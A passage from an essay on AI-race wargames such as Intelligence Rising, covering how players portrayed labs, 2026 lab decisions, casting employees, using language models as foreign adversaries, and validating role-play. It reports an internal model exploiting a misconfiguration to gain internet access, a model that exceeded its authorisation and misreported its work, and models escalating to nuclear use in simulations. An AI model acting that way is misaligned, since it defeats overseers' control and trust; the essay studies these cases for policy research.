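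A player who shares a profession with the rival lab's staff may still not know its chief executive's job. In the early games, Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of an American president's concerns and powers, but not those of a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab. Journalists explain a president's powers every day but write much less about how a lab's board, investors and senior researchers settle an argument over a release. Players' familiarity with the lab's culture can hide how little they know about the job. Since 2020 the heads of the labs have become public figures who publish long essays, so players today probably know more about what these executives think, though not necessarily about how they decide.

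### How players ran the companies

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the technology companies nearly always raced each other when all their research was public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe company teams poaching each other's researchers and favouring projects that would speed up their later research. The same teams spent much of their negotiating time telling their own government and the other side's how important AI safety was. Some backed up this message with safety research or a joint organisation.

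In private, companies trying to reach radically transformative AI mostly neglected safety and put most of their research effort into capabilities. They either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. As they came close, they hurriedly bought the safety research they had skipped and urged everyone else to do the same. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty that forbids advancing the frontier until the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. Players usually had Chinese companies work closely with their government, so this deceit came mainly from the American firms.

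When a team was ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator in almost every game asked whether it wanted to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the field's worries about safety and had argued for safety in character. The executives' decision mattered because companies that partnered with the American government often kept control over the final deployment. Players generally portrayed the companies as more irresponsible than either government.

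These findings rest partly on the facilitators' memory. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, and for about a quarter of the games someone also wrote a report for the client. The facilitators could easily misjudge how often companies neglected safety, but they would probably remember a team that had refused to deploy.

### What the companies did in 2026

The last of those games took place in July 2024, so readers can check the players' portrayals of the labs against what the labs did afterward.

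In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI said that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

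Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 12 September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and international coordination. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

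On this evidence the companies look more cautious than the people who played them, but OpenAI's decisions were different from the players'. OpenAI stopped training after an incident and cancelled a release, GPT-6.1, after failed tests. GPT-6.1 was an update to a product already on sale, and business customers do not want an AI system that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel it. OpenAI could also repair the mistake, and had a replacement on sale in less than two months. A team in Intelligence Rising decides only once, usually near the end of the game, whether to deploy a system that could transform the world or wreck it, when a rival may be about to do the same.

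A closer comparison would be a lab that withholds a model for fear of a catastrophe, even though customers would buy it and a competitor is preparing to release an equivalent. The employees' doubts come closest to this, but employees who doubt a model do not always decide whether to sell it.

In the game, the facilitator knows every team's secret research allocation, whereas outsiders know only what real companies disclose or employees leak. International Business Times observed that the product launches of early October "did not look like a pause". Anthropic released two models within ten days, one of them a cheap model, and OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. These launches are compatible with a sincere wish to slow the most advanced research, but they also resemble the game, in which companies talked about safety and competed as usual. An outsider would need to know how each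 lab was dividing its computing power between safety and capabilities to tell whether the wish was sincere.

### Why teams deployed anyway

Players may have refused to delay because the rules rewarded deployment, because they were playing a stock villain, or because they understood the competitive pressure on real companies. An organiser needs to know which, since only the last would be evidence about AI labs.

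Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, and its safety rules show how this affects a company. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone.

Suppose two labs are ready to deploy at the same time, and each has a 70 per cent chance that its system is safe. If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If one holds back, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 70 per cent, but only the other lab wins. Let a player value a shared win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe outcome in which only the rival wins at *v*. Deploying is worth 0.49 and holding back is worth 0.7*v*, so the player should hold back only if *v* is greater than 0.7.

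More generally, if the player's system is safe with probability *p* and the rival's with probability *q*, deploying is worth *pq* and holding back is worth *qv*. The *q* cancels, so the player should hold back only when *v* exceeds *p*, however reckless the rival is. The choice therefore turns on how well the player could live with the rival's victory, relative to the chance that the player's own system is safe. Someone who thinks a company exists to win will set *v* close to zero and deploy even a system that is very likely to fail.

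The end of the game has a similar effect. A team that waits on the last turn has no later turn to make its system safer, and after four hours of play most people probably want to see the dice rolled. Players did pause while there were still turns left in which it could help. In some games they stopped development before reaching artificial general intelligence to check its safety, which often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

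The early players may also have caricatured executives, because they knew so little about them. Someone who has never seen a release meeting may fall back on the ruthless founder of films and newspaper profiles. Organisers can encourage this cynicism. Contrary Research's brief for OpenBrain, for example, refers to China as a useful bogeyman. Intelligence Rising also has nobody playing a company's safety team, its lawyers, its board or the engineers who might resign, though a real chief executive would have to get past some of them to release a dangerous model.

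Four of the 43 games were for AI companies, and no team held back in those either, so caricature by outsiders can't be the whole explanation. Caricature may still contribute, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not name the companies, and a junior engineer at one may know its executives mainly through rumour.

The players may also have been right about the competitive pressure on labs. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei argued in his second essay that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut and advertised that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test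 of professional work. In the games, too, companies tried to avoid being the only ones to pay for safety. The facilitators saw this as shifting the cost onto governments, but a firm that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared doing so alone would ask governments for much the same thing.

Executives have an interest in saying that competition leaves them no choice, since it excuses them for carrying on. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, went further and called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that slowing frontier AI development would protect Anthropic from smaller and open-source competitors. Both may be right about who would gain, but a company can gain from a rule and still be under the competitive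 pressure it describes.

Competitive pressure probably explains why the teams raced. It explains less well why none of them ever stopped, since OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays of several weeks under similar pressure. The game's rules and the absence of colleagues such as a safety chief explain that better. An organiser can test this by adding two turns after the first deployment, so that teams have a reason to wait, and by having one player act as a safety chief who can resign publicly. If teams still deploy at once, that would strengthen the case that incentives are to blame.

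### Blind spots about competitors

In management research, Zajac and Bazerman (1991) argued in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* that decision makers typically have blind spots about competitors' contingent decisions, the ones that depend on what everyone else does. They used this to explain why industries build too much capacity, why new businesses fail and why companies overpay for acquisitions. For example, if every firm expands to meet a rise in demand and forgets that the others will expand too, they all end up with idle factories.

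In later work, *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma studied company founders, professionals who had considered starting a company and decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups decided whether to enter a market mostly by considering their own competence, and gave relatively little thought to how strong the competition was. Ng, Westgren and Sonka (2009), in *Competitive blind spots in an institutional field*, attribute such blind spots to overconfidence, but they propose a conceptual model and do not test it.

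Experience may not cure the problem. *eBay's Crowded Evenings* found that a disproportionate share of auctions on the site closed at the hours when most people were bidding, even though items were less likely to sell then and prices were lower. Sellers who had probably chosen their closing time deliberately were more likely to make this mistake. They seem to have thought about the buyers but overlooked the other sellers, who were thinking about the buyers too. Several labs that reach radically transformative AI on the same turn are in a similar position, though the parallel is loose because in Intelligence Rising a published breakthrough often helps them all arrive together.

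Most of this research is about managers who neglect a rival, which differs from mirror-imaging because they never ask what the rival will do. In both cases, nobody has worked out how the situation looks to the other company.

A faithful portrayal of an executive might need to include some of the executive's blind spots. A player who can see every team in the room is reminded of competitors more than a founder with a business plan is. But AI executives do pay attention to each other, and Sam Altman of OpenAI answered Amodei's September essay within hours. They are more likely to misjudge what the others would do if one lab paused. Before any company team decides on a pause, the facilitator can ask it to predict each competitor's response in writing, and then let the competitors respond.

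Consultants recommend war games as a remedy for misjudging rivals. Marla Capozzi, John Horn and Ari Kellen say in *McKinsey Quarterly*, as summarised in the Drucker Institute's *Blind Spots*, that companies launching new products commonly fail to anticipate their rivals' motives and actions. The three rely on their own experience, and they work with the kind of company that might commission a war game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found far more about business war games in practitioner magazines than in academic journals, perhaps because few academics have access to the companies that run them. Green's role-playing experiments are better evidence, since two of the disputes they used were between companies.

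*Competitive Cognition*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises research that associates high performance with plans tailored to each rival and situation. A game about AI labs should likewise give each company its own brief. The designers of Intelligence Rising included Microsoft partly because it had invested in OpenAI. They concede that start-ups developed many of the best systems and that they could not easily have modelled someone like Altman.

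### Casting lab employees as their rivals

Employees of one lab can make good players of another because they know how many people must approve a release, what it costs to leave a training cluster idle and how colleagues react when managers overrule a safety team. But they may simply play their own employer under a different name. Before the first turn, each player can name two ways the rival differs from their own employer, with a public source for each.

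The brief can help by using the same confidence labels as the Beijing brief. A brief for a lab based on OpenAI in November 2026 might read as follows.

> You run a leading AI lab. In September you cancelled a release because the model did not stay within its authorisation (high). You have since resumed training without internet access (high). You are raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and have postponed your stock market listing until next year (moderate). Many of your employees think that your strongest internal models are unsafe to release (moderate). If you stopped training altogether, your rivals would not follow (low). Decide who in the company can overrule you, and write it down before the first turn (assumption).

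A player who used to work at the rival lab may reveal its unpublished plans, and one who never worked there may reveal confidential information about their own employer by reasoning aloud from experience ("we'd never ship that without another month of testing"). Former employees of a lab should therefore play a different one. Players should use only public information, and nobody should confirm or correct a guess about a real company. The written reason for each move should refer to the brief and never to the player's workplace, because those notes may be kept after the game. Employees should also ask their legal department beforehand what they may discuss.

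A session for the staff of a single lab is the simplest to arrange because no competitor is present. However, the staff may all share the same picture of the rival, so it is useful to invite an investor or journalist who follows that company. The same confidentiality rules should apply to the guest.

Bringing employees of several labs together raises a question of competition law. In September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them, alleging that the executives' public agreement with Amodei's essay was part of an illegal deal to slow AI development. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. The claim is only an allegation, but employees of those same companies might negotiate a joint pause in a mixed session and write down the terms.

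American antitrust officials have been sceptical about giving AI companies a special exemption, but have accepted that some cooperation on safety is lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, suggests as a model a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats, as distinct from prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. An AI race game is largely about the pace of development, capabilities and the timing of releases, and the analysis warns that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle coordination on those subjects.

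The analysis also advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, keep their decisions independent and consider whom it might exclude. Applied to a game with players from several labs, that advice suggests these rules:

- An independent organiser limits the session to a stated safety question, such as how labs should warn each other when an AI agent escapes from a test environment.
- The companies, prices, release dates and quantities of computing power in the scenario are all invented.
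- Players don't discuss their employers' releases, customers, spending or hiring, even during breaks.
- A competition lawyer reads the scenario in advance and listens to the negotiations.
- Smaller developers can take part as well.
- The session ends without any joint commitment, and each company decides separately what to do about what it learned.

Organisers who plan a series of games can ask the US Justice Department for its view through its business-review process. Other countries have their own competition laws, so a game in London or Brussels needs local legal advice.

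If the lawyers still object, employees of one lab can play their own company while academics and former regulators play the competitors. The organiser then learns less about how labs misread each other. But the employees, who know the consequences of cancelling a release, would still have to decide whether to hold back a finished model, and could say afterwards which of their real colleagues would have tried to stop them.

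## Using a language model as the foreign player

An organiser who can't find a good human player for the foreign side can use a language model instead. A game like Intelligence Rising needs players for every session, whereas a model can play the same turn hundreds of times overnight. Using a model also spares a Chinese citizen from ordering an invasion of Taiwan in front of colleagues. The National Security Institute, which has tried the idea, argues that human red teams are expensive, hard to scale and limited by the availability and biases of individual analysts.

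A model has biases too, and they are harder to trace than a human player's. An organiser can ask a player where she learned about China, but developers seldom disclose what text they trained a model on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe one likely distortion. Published writing on nuclear strategy contains much theory about threats and many official statements meant to sound resolute, but little of what officials say in private about the limits of those threats.

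A language model may have been trained on more text about the Chinese government than any analyst has read, but it has no better information than a human player about how the leadership settles arguments over AI, so it has to guess.

### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the institute tested a model as the adversary in a game about the Arctic. A Russian drilling platform had anchored inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, with an escort from Russia's Northern Fleet. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance. They had thirty minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority vote. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though countries could still act alone. The model played Russia for five turns. The institute identifies it only as "ChatGPT 4.0", which was already old by then.

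The prompt resembled a role brief with a numerical weight for each Russian institution, the largest for Vladimir Putin's regime. It also included an escalation penalty, the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's did the same if the diplomatic backlash grew. The model had to use all this to produce one national decision per turn, with a rationale of two or three sentences and a line on each institution's view. A game master checked the answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

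The attachés found much of the model's play familiar. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing and others feared losing the argument in public, so the model's response divided the alliance much as a capable human opponent might have. The speed of the answers also kept the attachés under pressure, although that comes from using software and not from how Russia behaves.

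Four outside specialists on Russia reviewed the play afterwards. They and the attachés agreed that the model's Russia was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. It never used private contact between heads of state to coerce, as Russian leaders often have in crises, and it did not treat well-meant Western actions as hostile. One expert compared real Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken and saw little of that in the model's moves. The institute concluded that it had modelled an orderly bureaucracy, whereas Russian decisions in a crisis depend heavily on one man.

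These judgements are useful but hard to weigh. The reviewers knew that a machine had played Russia, and they had no human red cell facing the same moves for comparison. The attachés came from governments that expect Russia to use deniable pressure, and the model may have learned its version of Russian tactics from the same Western writing that shaped those expectations. If so, the attachés' recognition of the tactics shows only that they and the model share a view of Russia.

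The experts may well be right that the Kremlin is more volatile than the model, but Heuer's warning about calling foreign governments irrational applies to their criticism too. The institute says it wants a player that captures Russia's particular habits of risk-taking, not an irrational one.

### How much was the prompt

The institute blames its own prompt for most of the faults, and the details mostly support it.

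| What reviewers noticed | What the prompt contained | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Caution, with no direct nuclear threats | A penalty for escalation and no weight for emotion or brinkmanship | Prompt, perhaps the model too |
| Little sign of Putin's personality | The largest weight for his regime, but no account of his temperament | Prompt |
| Too little aggressive covert action | Two intelligence services, but not the GRU, Russia's military intelligence | Prompt |
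| Pressure that rose in even steps whatever NATO did | Adjustments of only 0.1 | Prompt |
| Moves with no clear purpose, such as a UN conference on the Arctic environment | No overall objective for the game | Prompt |
| A state without delays, corruption or shortages | Nothing, because the designers expected the model to know | Both |
| Special terms for gas exports to Poland, which buys no liquefied gas from Russia | Nothing | Model, and light checking |

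The first row is the hardest to settle. The escalation penalty favored caution, but perhaps only slightly, because it averaged three risks. A move certain to provoke NATO but safe at home and in Beijing would have carried only a third of the maximum penalty. The institute also suspects that the model contributed to the caution, since developers train such systems on a broad range of text and the systems tend to give measured, consensus-style answers.

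Other models have behaved very differently. Panda and Reddie discuss experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. One side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Panda and Reddie think this is to be expected from models trained on text full of deterrence theory. The institute also explains a timid model by its training text, so an organiser can't use this explanation to predict which kind of adversary a model will be.

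An organiser could easily separate the two effects, because the institute recorded every move. They would give the model the NATO decision from one recorded turn under four prompts: with and without the escalation penalty, and with and without a profile of Putin. They would collect twenty answers to each prompt, then repeat the test with a different model. If nuclear threats appear once the penalty is removed, the prompt caused the caution. If one model stays restrained under all four prompts and the other doesn't, the choice of model matters more. This works for only one turn at a time, because the attachés' later moves were replies to what Russia did in the original game.

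If the organisers write in Putin's profile that he cannot bear humiliation, and the model playing him then responds aggressively to a diplomatic snub, they have learned only that the model follows instructions. The claim about Putin is still the experts' opinion, and it should carry a source and a confidence level like any other entry in a role brief.

### Whether a model keeps to a character

A profile also helps only if the model acts on it. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested something close to this by giving the same crisis game to national security experts and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The players advise the American president in 2026, when a carrier group meets a mass of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses it regardless of their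 advice, and it misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The players next plan a response to a China that wants either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

The humans and the models played separately. For each simulated game, one model received the backgrounds of six players, wrote their discussion and stated their decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. The 2024 conference paper by Lamparth and colleagues used 107 experts in 21 teams, and the latest version has 214 experts in 48 teams.

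The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts chose 16 of them, GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less on this measure. Lamparth and colleagues also describe a "farcical harmony" among the simulated players, who rarely disagreed even when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue.

The most important finding for casting is that changing the simulated players' age, gender and profession made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. Neither did describing the whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This result compares simulated teams with one another, so the larger sample of experts does not strengthen it. Still, such extreme descriptions should have had an effect if the models were using them.

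All three models did play the first move differently when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, despite the instruction to avoid escalation. A model playing Beijing might therefore be influenced by the goals in its brief but not by the description of the decision-makers, which is the part Western organisers know least about.

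This is an inference, since every player in the experiment was on the American side and China was part of the script. Jaffer and Jones arranged the institute's 2023 Taiwan Strait game the same way, with staff members playing China. Lamparth and colleagues also say it is unclear whether separate models, each playing one person, would stay in character better than one model writing for six.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project of the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that serves American intelligence agencies. Snow Globe runs open-ended games, in which players can write any move they like and the software can respond. Its developers have given models the personas of historical foreign leaders, built from public sources such as Wikipedia, and report that personas can change the course of a game considerably.

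In a game in April 2025, six people chose AI assistants with set temperaments. The Aggressor assistant supplied detailed military options when a player asked for them, and the Tactician, unprompted, steered a question about Ukraine towards the country's immediate role. In earlier tests, a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards negotiation even when this contradicted its persona. GPT-3.5, a larger model, drifted less. Brennan and colleagues say that larger models often capture a persona more faithfully.

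Each Snow Globe assistant had only one character to maintain, which may explain why the characters were noticeable. The evidence is also weaker than Lamparth and colleagues' statistics, since it consists of the team's observations and a survey in which three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had helped. Some of the six players presumably did not answer, because three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

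A distinctive persona may also be inaccurate. An encyclopedia's account of Khrushchev includes what he did in Cuba, which the Kremlin specialists of 1962 did not know. A persona of Xi built from the same encyclopedia lacks that hindsight, because it contains only what outsiders have already seen.

Brennan and colleagues count invention as an advantage in a wargame, because a model has to blend real facts with a fictional world. That suits the countries with made-up names in their April game. In a game about real governments, invention led the model playing Russia to offer Poland special terms for gas that Poland doesn't buy. The same model made up a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited a treaty on safety at sea as its legal basis. The Latvian attaché happened to know that the treaty doesn't provide for such a zone, but players who knew less maritime law would have kept negotiating over it.

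### Models playing China, and models made there

Newer models have also played China itself. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same materials that students at American universities had used in four classroom simulations. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes. China was a role in two of the simulations, one on Taiwan and the trade war and the other on the Arctic. For each country, the player chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu of three to six, and the models also had to explain their choices.

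Across all the countries, the models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Random picks from menus of that length would match between a sixth and a third of the time, so second-round agreement was about what chance would produce. Agreement was lowest in the Arctic game.

The students are a questionable standard for judging how well a model plays China. They were studying in the United States and had read a short briefing, so they were as likely to mirror-image as any other Western player. A model that disagreed with them may have played China better or worse than they did.

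All six models relied heavily on the language of stability, coordination and reducing risk when explaining their actions, with little reasoning about how to gain an advantage over an opponent. Yet the actions they chose became significantly more severe between rounds. Because of this mismatch, such models are a poor source of the written reasons a control cell would want from its red cell. Another language model sorted the explanations into categories, and people checked only a sample, so the finding about the explanations is approximate.

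Using a Chinese-made model to represent China may not prevent American-leaning answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral values and compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All twenty models answered more like the Americans. On one survey, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers than the American models did, but the difference was only about a tenth of the size of the overall lean. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese also reduced the lean a little.

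Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because the companies keep their training methods secret. About half the text on the internet is in English, and Chinese developers may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones. Developers also train models to be harmless, and the Chinese respondents differed most from both the models and the Americans in their concern about harm.

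The survey is a weak guide to statecraft. It covered topics such as divorce, casual sex and corporal punishment, and left out questions on security and political regimes, some of which had no Chinese answers to compare. It also measured the views of ordinary citizens, and a Politburo member may differ from the average citizen in ways that nobody has surveyed. It does show that a model's Chinese origin is a poor reason to trust its portrayal of China, so organisers should not expect a system made in Hangzhou to supply the Chinese assumptions that their own players lack.

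A model's country of origin may matter more when it plays games than when it answers surveys. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Adl and Williams estimated from the moves how much each model valued things such as its own material gain, reciprocity and respect for norms. The Chinese-made models differed systematically from the Western ones in their profiles on power. Outcomes also varied by model. A peaceful American acquisition occurred in 1.9 per cent of the games, and only three of the eight models ever achieved it. DeepSeek V3.2, which dealt with Denmark throughout, did so most often.

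No model in this experiment played China, and Adl and Williams had no human players for comparison, so the profiles can't show which model would play Beijing more faithfully. The scenario's wording also strongly affected every model. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back down almost to normal.

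Adl and Williams also ran games in Danish and Mandarin, but their budget ran out before they could complete the full design, and they treat the differences between languages as exploratory. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous, so a model that races less when given a role brief in Chinese may simply have interpreted the goal differently.

### What a model can add to the red cell

All of these models are older than the ones an organiser would use now. Lamparth and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. Some of the faults are probably less severe in newer models, because Brennan and colleagues found that personas improved with model size, and Lamparth and colleagues expect more capable models to produce less farcical discussions.

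Borrowed assumptions may last longer, since the six models that Solopova and colleagues tested were much newer than GPT-4o and still explained nearly everything in terms of cooperation. None of the studies had a model play Beijing in a race to build advanced AI, where a model made by an AI company may also reflect its maker's opinions about the race.

The best use of a model at present is to test the role brief before anyone plays it. For example, an organiser could give a model the frontier and adoption briefs for China in the turn about remote access to chips, and ask for fifty responses to each. The organiser could then delete one entry at a time, such as the end date of the trade truce or the size of the compute gap, and ask again. If deleting an entry changes the responses sharply, a China expert with only an hour to review the brief should check that entry first. People may react to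 different parts of the brief than a model does, but trying dozens of versions on people would be impractical.

During play, a model can challenge a human red cell. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to help players think through an adversary's likely responses. In an AI game, the Chinese team would first write down its own move, so that the model doesn't influence it. A model that had read the same brief and public information would then suggest three different moves, with a reason for each, and the control cell would pass them to the team. The players would have to say why Beijing would reject each one. The suggestions can be useful even if they don't faithfully represent Beijing, because their purpose is to make the team defend a choice that felt natural. Three-quarters of respondents to the Snow Globe survey said their assistant had proposed something they hadn't considered.

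Models can also take over some of the control cell's clerical work. Panda and Reddie recommend them for drafting scenario updates, preparing answers to questions players are likely to ask, and searching the notes afterwards for places where a team's stated reasons don't match its decisions. A person still has to interpret the search results.

A model cannot yet reliably show what Beijing would do, or how likely Beijing is to do it. Suppose a model playing China steals an American lab's model weights in 70 of 100 runs. As Panda and Reddie put it, games between models provide data on models. The 70 percent figure describes how one system behaves under one prompt, and a thousand runs would only measure that behavior more precisely.

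Green's role-playing experiments became more accurate when he combined many groups, because different people made different mistakes. A hundred runs of one model share the same training, so an error in how it portrays China will probably recur in most of them. Combining several models may not help much either, since all twenty of Haslett and colleagues' models leaned the same way.

Some organisers will use a model to play China anyway, because they have no one else. They should tell the other players, and have someone who knows China check each move before the players see it, more thoroughly than the game master did in the Arctic game. They should also publish the exact version of the model and the full prompt, because companies replace their models every few months and the next version may play China differently.

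## Testing how faithful the role was

When a game ends, the control cell has a list of the foreign team's moves and, ideally, a written reason for each. Organisers can test that record in four ways, and a team can pass one test and fail another. Area experts who did not play can rate the moves. Experts can also try to tell the moves apart from the real actor's decisions. Other casts can play the same scenario. Finally, organisers can wait and compare the moves with what the actor later does.

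### Ratings by experts who did not play

The armed forces call this kind of test face validation. An American army pamphlet, quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Face Validation* (2019), describes it as experts comparing a simulation's structure and output with "their estimation of the real world". The comparison is only as good as their estimate. A specialist who believes China is secretly racing to AGI will give high marks to a Chinese team that steals model weights.

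Raters' biases can affect their scores even when they are judging something visible. *Validating computational human behavior models*, a thesis on military simulation, reports that experts' biases had a statistically significant effect on how they assessed people's skills in urban combat. A different rating scale could reduce the effect. The sheet below describes each score, which probably leaves less room for taste than asking raters to score a move's realism from one to ten.

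| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | The move serves an aim for which the team has no evidence | It serves a documented aim but ranks it oddly | It serves a documented aim and gives up what the actor would give up |
| **Constraints** | The team ignores a limit that would have stopped the move | It notices the limit but pays too little for it | It pays a realistic price or finds a way round that the actor really has |
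| **Way of deciding** | The actor could not have decided this way or this fast | The right people take part, at the wrong speed or without objections | The people, the objections and the speed are all plausible |

Raters also need a "cannot judge" option. For any score below 2, they add a letter, M for mirror-imaging or C for caricature. They should see the move, the reason for it and what the team knew at the time, but not how the game ended or who played. By contrast, the Russia specialists who reviewed the Arctic game knew they were judging a machine.

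It is best not to add up the three scores, because a respectable total can hide a serious failure. The imaginary American who played Vajpayee in April 1998 would get 2 for goals, 2 for constraints and 0 for way of deciding. That makes four out of six, even though this player's India never tested a bomb and the real India did so that May.

Raters who give a low score should also name a historical precedent that supports it. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who worked from similar past conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method. If a rater says that Beijing would never decide so quickly, the organiser can ask for a case in which it decided slowly.

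### When raters disagree

Suppose the Chinese team responds to the American rule on remote access to chips by offering joint testing of advanced models. Three specialists score the move separately.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Constraints | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Way of deciding | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Constraints and way of deciding have the same average score. But all three raters think the team underestimated how damaging it would be for China to show Americans how far behind it is, while A and B strongly disagree about how Beijing would reach the decision. The organiser should ask A and B why. If A says that the armed forces would have to consent, and B says that the trade negotiators could make the offer alone, they disagree about a fact, and a document or another specialist may settle it. If they disagree about whether Xi would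 want the tests at all, probably nothing public will settle it. The game report should then print both scores, and the organisers can run another session under each view.

Raters can revise their scores once after reading each other's reasons, but the organisers should also keep the original scores, because a junior specialist may defer to a famous one. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* recommends openly debating competing perspectives and revisiting key recommendations several times.

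Agreement between raters can also mislead. Suppose two raters each judge 20 moves and each calls 16 faithful. They agree on 14 moves, or 70 per cent, but only one of those is a move both consider unfaithful. Two people who each said "faithful" at random 80 per cent of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

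### A blind test against the real record

For this test, the organisers collect real decisions by the Chinese government and decisions from the game, and rewrite them all in the same plain style. For each of 20 questions, they toss a coin to decide whether to use a real decision or one from the game. An expert who hasn't seen the game then labels each one "real" or "game". The organisers use a coin because an expert who knew there were ten of each could work out the last few by elimination.

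An expert who is only guessing has an even chance on each of the 20 questions, so all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. At least 16 answers are right in 6,196 of them, or about 0.6 per cent. A guesser gets 11 or more right about 41 per cent of the time. A score of 16 is therefore strong evidence that the expert can tell the game from reality, but a score of 11 is not.

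Even so, a score of 11 doesn't prove that the two sets are indistinguishable. An organiser might take 15 correct answers out of 20 as proof that an expert can tell them apart, since guessing reaches that score only about 2 per cent of the time. An expert who can spot the difference 70 per cent of the time would reach it in only about 42 per cent of tests. A hundred questions would almost always reveal the ability, but few organisers could find the fifty or so suitable Chinese decisions about AI. Having five experts judge the same twenty decisions is not a substitute, because the same questions may fool all of them.

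If experts can't tell the players' moves from real decisions, the play is plausible to people who know the country, but it may not predict what the government would do. A Chinese team that answered every American measure with a protest and a promise of countermeasures would probably pass, and nobody would learn what Beijing would do if it took the lead in AI. Because the real decisions are public ones from ordinary times, the organisers also have to leave out the game's secret moves and most of its last turns.

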